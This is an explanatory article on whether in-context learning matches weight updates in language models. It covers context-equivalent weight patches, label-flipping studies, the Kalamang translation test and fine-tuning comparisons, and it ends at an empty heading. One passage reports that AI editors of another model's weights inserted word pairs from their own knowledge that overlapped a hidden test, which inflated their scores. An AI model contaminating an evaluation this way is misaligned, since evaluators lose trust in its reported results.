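The formula holds for W = [1 2], A(x) = (1, 0) and ΔA = (0, 1). With context, the attention output is (1, 1), and W maps it to 1 + 2 = 3. Without context, the attention output is (1, 0). Because W ΔA is 2 and ‖A(x)‖² is 1, M = [2 0] and the changed matrix is [3 2], which also maps (1, 0) to 3.

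M = [2 5] would also have worked, because the second entry is multiplied by zero. Dherin and colleagues proved that their formula gives the smallest possible change, measured by the sum of the squared entries. This change doesn't alter W's effect on any direction perpendicular to A(x).

In most transformers, part of the attention output bypasses the feed-forward network and is added to its result. Dherin and colleagues account for the context's effect on that part with a second patch, to the bias, a vector that the network adds to its output. With both patches in every layer, a ten-layer transformer trained on regression gave the same outputs with and without context, to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position and to a more accurate model of a standard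 block, and confirmed it on a five-layer regression transformer.

### The same result in Gemma 3

Many current language models have no such bias. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, published at the ICML conference, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) worked out the patches for the blocks in Google's Gemma models. A Gemma block multiplies its input by two matrices where the simple block has one, and each gets a rank-one patch of the same form. A vector that scales the network's output takes the role of the bias. To patch a whole model, they first run it with the context and record every layer's output. They then run it without the context and patch each layer in turn so that its output matches the record.

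Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with five text prompts. At each token, they compared the original model, which had the prompt, with the patched model, which didn't. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models' tokens always matched. In bfloat16, a commonly used 16-bit format, only 87.5% matched, because the patch to the scaling vector involves dividing by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised the match to 100%. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context, and on Falcon-7B, which needed no stabilising even in bfloat16.

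When the two models predicted different tokens, the patched one continued with the original's token, so that one mismatch couldn't affect the rest of the text. This suits the test, because the equivalence follows from algebra and the open question was whether rounding errors would stay small across all the layers of a real model.

### What the equivalence does not show

The patch depends on the query. Suppose a second query, with the same context and the same W = [1 2], has A(x) = (0, 1) and ΔA = (1, 0). The result with context is again 3, but the patched matrix from the first query, [3 2], gives 2 without it. The second query needs the patch [0 1], which makes the matrix [1 3]. The equivalence doesn't guarantee that a single matrix can reproduce the context's effect for every query, so it doesn't give an evaluator new weights w' to test with an empty context.

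When the model writes a longer answer, Goldwaser and colleagues recompute the patches for every new token, which must now absorb the tokens already written as well as the prompt. Each time, they first run the original model with its full context, so the answer is known before the patches are computed. In ordinary use, the software neither computes nor stores the patches, and the model's file stays the same.

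Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single patch that would approximate the effect of the context for all queries. They fitted one to as many as 100 sample queries in a one-layer regression transformer, and it worked well on new queries. That patch is a real weight change that could be saved and reused, but it is an approximation, and someone has to compute it.

The existence of a patch also does not show that a model has learned anything. The formula holds even for a network with random weights or a context full of nonsense. It still holds when attention is replaced by a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Dherin and colleagues found that the patch settled down as more examples arrived when the model used attention, but kept changing erratically when it used a recurrent network. Recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning even though their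 patches are also exact.

The patch need not resemble a training step either. Suppose the right answer to the first query is 0. The output without context is 1, which is too high, so a gradient step on W would lower its first entry. The patch instead raises that entry from 1 to 3, because it reproduces the context's effect on the output, whether or not that effect brought the output closer to the right answer.

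Dherin and colleagues show that, as the context grows token by token, the patches can be written as a series of gradient steps. But they point out that any series of additive changes can be written that way if the loss is chosen to fit. The loss is one that a person would have picked for the task only in special cases. With linear attention and suitable weights, for example, it is the squared error of the regression, and the formula reduces to the kind of step that von Oswald and colleagues described.

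There is some evidence that the resemblance extends further. Dherin and colleagues compared the patches with actual fine-tuning of W on the same examples, in a one-layer transformer with softmax attention trained on regression. Both reduced the test error in much the same way, and the two changes to W pointed in similar directions. But the model was tiny, with two numbers in each x, and they did not make this comparison for a language model. Goldwaser and colleagues, who did use language models, state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

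### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

Some researchers have made the stronger claim about language models themselves. According to Dherin and colleagues, Dai and colleagues experimented with large GPT models on language tasks in 2023 and concluded that in-context learning works as implicit fine-tuning, although their formal analysis assumed linear attention. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi examined this claim in a position paper, *Do pretrained transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?* There are several reasons to doubt the claim.

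One difference from GPT-3 is that the regression models were trained only on the kind of task they were later tested on, with clean pairs and a known loss. GPT-3 was trained to predict ordinary text, and the regression results don't imply that this leads to the same weights. Garg and colleagues left open how far language models do anything comparable, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

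A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so the sum in the worked example is 28 in any order. The large effect of example order on GPT-3's accuracy is therefore also hard to reconcile with a single step on the whole set. It is easier to reconcile with gradient descent that takes one example at a time, where order does matter and the latest examples often count most. *Calibrate Before Use* reported a bias towards labels near the end of the prompt, which would fit that version.

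The most direct evidence comes from looking inside language models. The label-copying circuit that Gao and Gao traced seems to look up its answer, and nothing in it obviously corresponds to reducing an error. But lookup and error reduction can overlap. In the table above, the prediction after one gradient step from zero is a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by the similarity between its x and the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is also kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples without training.

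A single step of gradient descent from zero can be the same computation as looking up similar examples. The two differ when there are several steps, because later steps of gradient descent work on the errors that earlier ones left. To show that a language model learns by multi-step gradient descent, researchers would have to find those errors in its activations, shrinking from layer to layer the way the labels 2, 4 and 6 shrank to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Von Oswald and colleagues' evidence of this kind comes from small regression models.

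An evaluator doesn't need to wait until researchers settle whether the forward pass performs something like gradient descent, because the weights stay the same either way, unlike those of a system that takes real gradient steps during a test.

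## Relabelled examples and an unseen language

Labelled film reviews can teach a model to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, or just show it which answers the tester wants. Researchers call it task learning when the model gains the ability from the examples, and task recognition when the examples only indicate which existing ability to use.

If a few-shot gain comes from task recognition, the zero-shot score understates what the weights can do, and a clearer instruction might have raised that score just as much. If the gain comes from task learning, the model can do the task only while the examples are in its context. To tell these apart, researchers have given models demonstrations with wrong or meaningless labels, and material they had hardly seen in training.

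### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the label of every demonstration with one drawn at random from the task's own labels, so that "A warm and funny family film" might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, much less than they should if the models were learning the task from their examples. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

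Even labels that were always wrong did little harm in some cases. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. On classification, wrong labels lowered its score by nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues took the texts from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Prompts with only the texts or only the labels scored about the same as prompts without demonstrations, or lower. So the demonstrations helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers, and the format for pairing them.

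Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels. In a broader sense, they said, the models did learn, by adapting to the format and the kind of text. They also expected in-context learning to fail on tasks whose link between input and label was not already in the weights.

Some effects are much larger than these averages, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. Random labels are also a fairly weak test. On a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are still correct, so the examples don't consistently follow a different rule.

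### Flipped and invented labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the label of every demonstration, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that ignored the flip would keep its usual score and one that followed it perfectly would score close to zero. The prompts had 16 demonstrations per label, and the scores are averages over six two-label tasks.

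The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%. Smaller models' scores changed little and often stayed above 50%. GPT-3's score dropped to about 50%, so the examples stopped it from relying on the labels' usual meaning but did not get it to adopt the reverse.

In a second experiment, the labels were "foo" and "bar", as in Gao and Gao's prompts, so the models could learn which label went with which kind of text only from the examples. Replacing ordinary labels with these reduced accuracy very little in large models and more in small ones. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights performed close to chance, while the one with 540 billion performed well above it.

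Instruction tuning raised the smallest PaLM's score with invented labels by 9.6 points. But with flipped labels, none of the tuned PaLM models scored below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning makes models better at learning labels from examples, but strengthens their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to follow flipped labels to model size. The PaLM comparisons support this best, because those models differ only in size. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and Wei and colleagues count GPT-3 as "small" because it behaves like the small models, although it has almost three times as many weights as the middle-sized PaLM model.

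### Why the results seemed to conflict

Randomizing the labels made little difference in one set of experiments, but flipping them could reverse a model's answers in the other. The choice of models partly explains this. GPT-3 was the only model in the random-label experiments with more than 20 billion weights, and it didn't follow flipped labels either. The experiments also tested different things, since random labels show whether a model needs correct labels, while flipped labels show whether it will follow labels that contradict its training. A model could rely on its training when the labels are random and still follow them when they are consistently flipped.

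Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the result of the random-label test also depends on the measure. They repeated the test with the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and recorded both accuracy and the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label. If random labels lower that probability from 0.90 to 0.54, for example, the model still picks the correct label, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the logarithm falls by 0.51.

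That was the average fall for LLaMA-2 70B on film reviews, and random labels made this model worse on all nine tasks. Smaller models were often less affected. Falcon 7B, for example, fell by 0.20 on film reviews. On some tasks the smaller models were close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The effect of random labels also grew with the number of demonstrations, so a test with only 16 will understate it.

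Kossen and colleagues also tested a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors, labelled some with the writer's name, and asked the models who had written an unlabelled one. All but one model did better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models may have known in general how writing styles differ, but they could only have learned these two styles from the prompt, so this is task learning even in the strict sense that Min and colleagues had in mind.

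Even the smaller models often followed the flipped labels to some extent, which contradicts the claim that small models ignore the examples. But the learning was incomplete, and the large models remained less certain of flipped labels than of ordinary ones. This gap had stopped closing by the time the context window was full, so Kossen and colleagues doubt that more examples would have removed it. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. Current models, which have much longer context windows and more training in following instructions, might do better.

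The models also gave more weight to recent examples. When the labels switched from ordinary to flipped halfway through a prompt, the models tended to follow the flipped labels, and when the order was reversed, they tended to follow the ordinary ones. A conventional learning algorithm would treat both halves equally.

### Copying an example or following the rule

A model that gets invented labels right may still not have worked out a rule. It can find the most similar example and copy its label, much as the circuit that Gao and Gao traced does. On most tests, copying and following the rule lead to the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task on which they don't. A shortened prompt of this kind might look like this:

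```
red tav = tav-ka
blue mip = mip-ro
one sel = sel-um
many dob = dob-ex
red one fal = fal-ka-um
red many gid = gid-ka-ex
blue one pon = pon-ro-um
blue many kes =
```

The rule adds an ending for the colour and then one for the number, which gives "kes-ro-ex". The closest example is the other blue one, and copying its endings gives "kes-ro-um". The words and endings change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

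Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models with up to 13 billion weights. Six models clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference:

| Model | Copied answer's share of the two probabilities | Correct answer ranked first of four |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 80% | 7% |
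| Pythia-2.8B | 73% | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 100% |

Guessing would put the correct answer first 25% of the time, and Pythia-12B did much worse. A model that ignored the context would have scored close to 25%, so Pythia-12B's errors came from using the context wrongly. For Pythia-2.8B, deleting only the closest example made the correct answer the more probable of the two, on average, while deleting unrelated lines had almost no effect.

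A model can also change how it uses its context without becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues blocked OLMo-2-7B's attention to different parts of the prompt throughout its training. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value ("many" in the example) came to affect the answer more than the ending in the closest example did. The model was therefore relying more on the right part of the prompt long before its accuracy rose above chance, at about 1.5 trillion tokens.

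Learning invented labels and combining rules appear to be separate skills. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on exercises that pair a term's definition with a question about it, its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on a question-sorting dataset, but its tendency to copy in the word-ending task did not change. A good score with labels like "foo" and "bar" therefore doesn't show that a model can combine rules from its prompt. All of these results come from one artificial task and fairly small models, and frontier models may behave differently.

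De Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* uses tasks from formal language theory, where exact rules determine the right answer. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, the study covered four models and nine families of tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, as one would expect of a learner. De Wynter also points out that the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes, but relies on its prior knowledge and the examples. He found that the ability carried over only partly to unseen tasks, which is consistent with a model that picks up regularities in its examples without reliably finding the rule behind them. Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic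 algorithm.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

Label experiments change a small part of a task that the model mostly knows. Tanzer and colleagues went further in *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023) by having a model translate between English and Kalamang, a newly documented language with almost no presence on the web. The model's main source is a 500-page grammar book. It also gets a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test. Google included the test in its evaluation of Gemini 1.5, whose context window can hold the whole book.

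The early results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading its grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) raised several objections in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* There were only 50 test sentences in each direction, all short and easy. In the Gemini evaluation, the person who provided the human comparison was not fluent in Kalamang and rated both the model's translations and their own. Nobody had checked which part of the book the model was using, although the book contains more than a thousand example sentences translated into English.

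Aycock and colleagues separated these examples from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures the overlap in characters and words with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
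| Translated examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few examples chosen for each test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples and word pairs alone provided 19.8 of the 23.4 points that the whole book added when translating into Kalamang, and the entire gain when translating into English. In a tidier layout with glosses, the examples came within 0.7 points of the whole book when translating into Kalamang. In the last row, about 800 tokens of examples, chosen because they contained words similar to those in the test sentence, scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book in the same direction.

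On their own, the explanations roughly doubled the score, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Across their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the prompts with explanations fitted the same trend. They compared too few prompts to rule out a small benefit from the grammar itself. But they found much the same with Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. Translating into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the examples from a grammar book, and 22.2 with the whole book.

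They also tested tasks that depend more directly on grammar, such as telling a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. Providing the whole book again worked no better than providing only its examples. Adding a 68,400-token list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, raised accuracy by up to 3 points over the examples alone. For predicting word-by-word glosses, the same list added only 0.7 points in a test of 447 words. Gemini may therefore be able to use grammatical information presented as a list of features, but the evidence is thin.

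The Kalamang gain is partly learning and partly recognition. Gemini got the Kalamang words from its context, since it could hardly translate anything without that context. It could already use English and treat a translated sentence as a template for a new one. *CL-bench* (2026) treats this combination as a separate ability, "context learning", in which the knowledge is new but the model supplies the reasoning. It uses "in-context learning" only for learning from examples that demonstrate a pattern.

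Aycock and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer models that reason at length before answering may benefit more from the explanations. *Cartridges*, a later paper on storing long contexts compactly, used the benchmark for translation into English, the direction in which Gemini gained nothing from adding the explanations to the examples. A good score there may mainly show that the method preserves access to words and sentences.

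### Controls for a few-shot gain

These experiments give an evaluator four ways to find out where a gain from demonstrations comes from:

| Control | What it takes away | If the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Format only: unrelated texts with random words as labels | Everything except the layout | The model mainly needed to see the form of the answer |
| Shuffled labels | The link between each text and its label | The model probably knew the task already |
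| Invented labels | The usual meaning of the labels | The model works out the labels from the examples |
| Unseen material | Anything it could remember from training | The context supplied the missing information |

The controls for format and labels can divide a gain into parts. Suppose that a model labels 70% of film reviews correctly without demonstrations and 85% with them, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that it scores 76% with format-only demonstrations and 82% with shuffled labels. Then:

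A(w, format only) − A(w, empty) = 76 − 70 = 6

A(w, shuffled labels) − A(w, format only) = 82 − 76 = 6

A(w, correct labels) − A(w, shuffled labels) = 85 − 82 = 3

Of the 15 points, 6 come from the layout, 6 from seeing real reviews and the possible answers, and 3 from the correct pairing. An evaluator who saw only the 15-point gain might conclude that the model had learned from its prompt how to judge reviews, when most of the gain didn't depend on correct labels. Recording the probabilities of the correct labels is also useful, because accuracy can stay the same while those probabilities fall.

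A large drop with shuffled labels is harder to interpret. The model may have needed the correct labels to learn the task, or it may have been able to do the task already and followed the bad labels anyway. Text-davinci-002 scored 22.5% with flipped labels on tasks it could do well. Kossen and colleagues also mention that a capable model might detect that the answers are random and imitate them. A zero-shot test with a clear instruction helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that does well on it can't have needed the labels.

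Invented labels avoid this problem because they have no usual meaning to contradict. But the model can still use its training to tell the two kinds of text apart, so success shows only that it learned which label goes with which kind. To test whether the model can learn the distinction itself, the evaluator needs material like the private messages, where the distinction is also new.

Unseen material also guards against memorised test questions. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that demonstrations usually bring out more memorised training data than a zero-shot prompt does, even when the demonstrations have no labels. Where demonstrations improved on the zero-shot score, performance and memorisation were very strongly correlated. A gain on a public dataset could therefore come from the model recalling the dataset, though the correlation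 doesn't prove that memorisation caused the improvement. Such a gain could persist when the labels are shuffled and be mistaken for task recognition. Private or newly written questions rule out this kind of recall, provided that the evaluator keeps them out of later training data.

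## The same material read in context or trained into the weights

Private messages and a Kalamang grammar book can give a model new information, at least while they stay in its context. A developer could instead fine-tune the model on the same material and leave the context empty. To compare the two approaches, we compare A(w, s) with A(w', empty), where the state s and the data used to train w' contain the same information.

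Many early comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning used models of different sizes for the two methods, as Mosbach and colleagues pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023). A large prompted model may have beaten a small fine-tuned one simply because it was larger. When Mosbach and colleagues used the same models for both methods, they found that fine-tuned models could also generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data, which had seemed to be a strength of in-context learning.

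### Invented facts and their reversals

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a training set of facts about things that don't exist, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They either put the training set in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on it. They then tested the model on questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

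One test used a hundred such comparisons, each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The model had to choose, for example, between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another test used 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." For that pair, the model had to rate "All troff are yomp" above five other statements. Without the training set, it did no better than chance on either test.

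In-context learning beat fine-tuning on both tests, clearly on the syllogisms and by less on the reversals. The difference was greatest on a dataset of fictional celebrities from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2024). The training text always put some celebrities' names before their descriptions and presented other celebrities in both orders. The model was then given descriptions of the name-first celebrities and had to pick each one's name from four options. It got almost every answer right with the dataset in its context but almost every answer wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always favoured names that had followed a description in training, which belonged to other celebrities.

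The fact about femp and glon shows why reversal is hard for a fine-tuned model. Training adjusts the weights so that each word becomes more probable after the words before it. Treating each invented word as one token, the last term of the loss for this sentence is

−log p(glon | femp are more dangerous than)

A gradient step therefore makes "glon" more probable after "femp are more dangerous than". The probability of the reversed sentence, "glon are less dangerous than femp", depends on what the model predicts after "glon are", which no term in the loss measures. Training on one sentence therefore doesn't necessarily make the other more probable, even though they mean the same thing.

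When the fact is in the context, the model can retrieve it whichever of the two names the question starts with. The vector at "glon" holds information from "femp are more dangerous than", and when "glon" appears again in the question, attention heads can match the two occurrences and retrieve that information. The model also has to change "more" to "less" when the order is reversed, which it has learned to do from ordinary English.

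Fine-tuned models get some reversals right. For a larger test, Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". They wrote these facts into 2,200 short documents. After fine-tuning, the model did better than chance at turning "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds", perhaps because other facts about gruds pointed to the same answer. In-context learning still did better on reversals and syllogisms, but it helped very little with categories for which the training set gave only one fact.

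For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, so the model did not get quite the same information in context as in training. They used fewer documents because the facts were partly redundant and the model did worse with longer contexts. The in-context score also fell considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, which suggests that invented words make long contexts harder to use.

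Model size matters too. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Both Gemini models date from 2024, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering.

### Training on the inferences as well

A model that can reverse a fact in its context can also write the reversal as training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model do this with two prompts. In one, they asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence on its own. In the other, they included the full training set and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original documents and these inferences.

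This largely fixed the failure. On the fictional celebrities, the fine-tuned model now scored about as high as the model with the dataset in its context, and on several other tests it scored higher. Fine-tuning on the additional sentences worked better when each was a separate training example. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the second contributes little to the gradient.

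The additional sentences contain only what already followed from the documents. The repaired model therefore had the same information as the ordinary fine-tuned one, but it used more compute. The first prompt also included examples of reversals, which were one of the things the test measured. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask would have to rely more on the second, more general prompt.

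Lampinen and colleagues also tried a made-up mathematical procedure in place of facts. The in-context score hardly changed as they added examples, while the fine-tuned score kept rising. In-context learning scored higher mainly when there were few examples.

### Formal languages

Fine-tuning does better when the test asks for more of what the training set contained. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages made of strings that follow exact rules. A much shortened version of one of them looks like this:

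```
P = 31 or 123
Q = 65 or 645
R = 987 or 87
S = P R Q  or  R Q P
```

Each choice is between two equally likely options. The string 318765 is in the language because it consists of P, R and Q in an allowed order, and its probability is 1/16. The string 318775 differs by one digit and breaks the rules. The full grammar has more levels. One of its strings takes 23 such choices to produce, so its probability is about one in eight million. The language is therefore very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, and the researchers can check every string against the rules.

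Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They gave both methods the same strings without instructions, using up to 1,024 where the context window allowed. They then checked whether each model gave correct strings a lower loss than strings with a single error. They scored this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Comparing loss on new strings directly would be unfair, because the methods use different prompts as well as different weights.

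Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, raised every model's score above 0.99. In-context scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models, and its lead grew as the number increased. In-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

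Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models outside the training distribution, on languages made by changing one to five rules of the grammar, without giving them any new examples. The two methods now did about equally well, and both generalised well only to the language with one changed rule.

This ranking differs from the one on invented facts, but the two experiments test different abilities. Ghosh and colleagues test whether a model can recognise more strings of the same kind, which is close to what gradient descent trains it to do. Reversing "femp are more dangerous than glon" requires the model to use the same information in a new form. Ghosh and colleagues also used base models, most of them small, while the experiment on invented facts used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had instruction tuning.

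In both experiments, in-context learning also depended on familiar material. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that the model had barely seen in training, in-context scores were at their lowest, while fine-tuning scores changed less. Evaluators who use nonsense words to rule out prior knowledge may therefore put in-context learning at a disadvantage.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

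A model can reach the same score through in-context learning and fine-tuning without learning the same thing from each. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3-8B to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes called "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is a point on a grid, a straight line separates the classes. They used the same examples in the same order for both methods, up to 200 per class, and tested the model on all 10,000 points.

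Accuracy rose at a similar rate with either method, but the errors differed. When the examples were in the context, the model tended to extend a label along the row or column of an example it had seen. It also tended to answer according to which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. The line that best fitted its answers was steeper than the true line when that was at 30 degrees, and flatter when it was at 60. This bias towards 45 degrees was weaker with fine-tuning.

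The order of the examples could override the task. When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new point the class that came next in the pattern, even when that point was one of the labelled examples. A pattern that repeated only every eight examples had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the activations at the last token. After fine-tuning, the vectors in the middle layers collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each class. In-context learning kept more of the differences between individual inputs. LoRA reduced the collapse but did not prevent it, and the same contrast between fine-tuning and in-context learning appeared in Qwen3-8B. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning generalises less well from few examples because it suppresses features that are unnecessary for the training task. That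 would fit the reversal results, but they studied a single sorting task and did not test whether preventing the collapse improves generalisation.

### What a weight edit is worth in examples

Gradient descent isn't the only way to put a task into the weights. In weight-space programming, one language model reads the weights of another and edits them directly. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared this with prompting and fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The six tasks included finding opposites, naming capitals, translating words into French and adding 7. Without examples, the model scored close to zero. With examples, its average accuracy was:

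| Number of examples | In the context, % | Fine-tuning of all weights, % | LoRA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 8 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

In-context learning was ahead up to 16 examples but gained almost nothing from another 16, while both kinds of fine-tuning were still improving.

The editors were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Each received 16 examples and a Python session with the small model loaded, and could run the model at most 50 times but could not compute gradients. The finished edits averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% with no examples in the prompt. Including unfinished attempts as they stood, the range is 80.5% to 92.6%.

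Skianis and Likas report that edited models with no examples in the prompt do about as well as the unedited model with eight. The averages for finished edits suggest that an edit is worth somewhat more than eight examples, which gave the unedited model 85.1%. But the gains from editing and from examples don't simply add up, since adding one example to the prompt lowered the edited models' scores by 5 to 18 points.

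Most editors measured how the examples shifted the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, and wrote that shift into the weights. In a typical small edit, a unit in the feed-forward network detects the format of the prompt and adds the shift. A single saved edit works for every question in that format, whereas the patches that Dherin and colleagues derived depend on the query. Skianis and Likas also tried averaging these query-specific patches over the 16 examples. This gave only 13%, although they think a better implementation might improve on that.

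Fable 5.1's edits rely on the prompt's format, which limits how widely the exchange rate applies. When the prompt said "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Input:" and "Output:", accuracy with the edits fell to 13%. Examples in the context still gave 89%, and fine-tuning all the weights gave 56%. In a separate experiment, Skianis and Likas told GPT-6 Astra that they would test four wordings. Its average across them rose from 32% to 78%, but its score on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

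The editors also had information that the fine-tuning runs lacked. In about half of the runs examined, the editor added word pairs from its own knowledge, and some of these pairs were in the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas prohibited this, Gemini 4 Argon's edits scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 81.0%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for fine-tuning on the same 16 pairs.

They also tested edits on school mathematics problems, using the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B:

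| Condition | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Unedited, problem only | 40.8 |
| Unedited, with "Let's think step by step" | 59.0 |
| Edited, problem only | 59.1 |
| Unedited, with 16 worked solutions | 67.4 |

Averaged over four runs, the edit closed 69% of the gap between prompting with the bare problem and prompting with sixteen worked solutions (18.3 of 26.6 points). It helped about as much as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and combining the two brought no further gain. After the edit, nearly all of the model's answers included reasoning. The edit therefore seems to have triggered an ability the model already had, and probably taught it little new mathematics.

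### What a fair comparison equalises

| Factor | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|
| Model | A larger model may win whichever method it uses |
| Examples | One side may have additional material, as the editors did |
| Passes over the examples | Too few can leave a fine-tuned model half trained |
| Compute | Writing out inferences for training takes additional work |
| Prompt format | A change to the weights may work only with the wording used in training |
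| Tuning effort | One side may get a careful search for good settings and the other only the defaults |

Some earlier studies were misleading because they fine-tuned for too few passes over the data. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Yin and colleagues (2024) used one pass and Awadalla and colleagues (2022) used two to five, and both concluded that in-context learning was better. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the best number of passes had a median of 7.5 for the Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama 3. Using the same number for both methods would also be unfair, because repeating the examples in the context lowered the in-context scores. Each method should use the number that works best for it, chosen on separate questions.

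Compute is harder to equalise because fine-tuning uses most of it before the test and in-context learning uses most of it during the test. Suppose the material is 100,000 tokens long and fine-tuning goes through it 50 times. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the fine-tuning takes about as much as reading 15 million tokens. A model that rereads the material for every question reaches that total after 150 questions. If the software keeps the key-value cache between questions, it takes far more questions to reach the same total. Ghosh and colleagues equalised the data but not the compute. An evaluator who can't equalise both should at least report the compute used and the number of questions.

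Fine-tuning and in-context learning should also get similar tuning effort. Skianis and Likas used 30 separate items to choose the learning rate and number of steps for fine-tuning. The equivalent for in-context learning would be to use the same 30 items to choose the order and wording of the examples.

### Can a long context replace weight updates?

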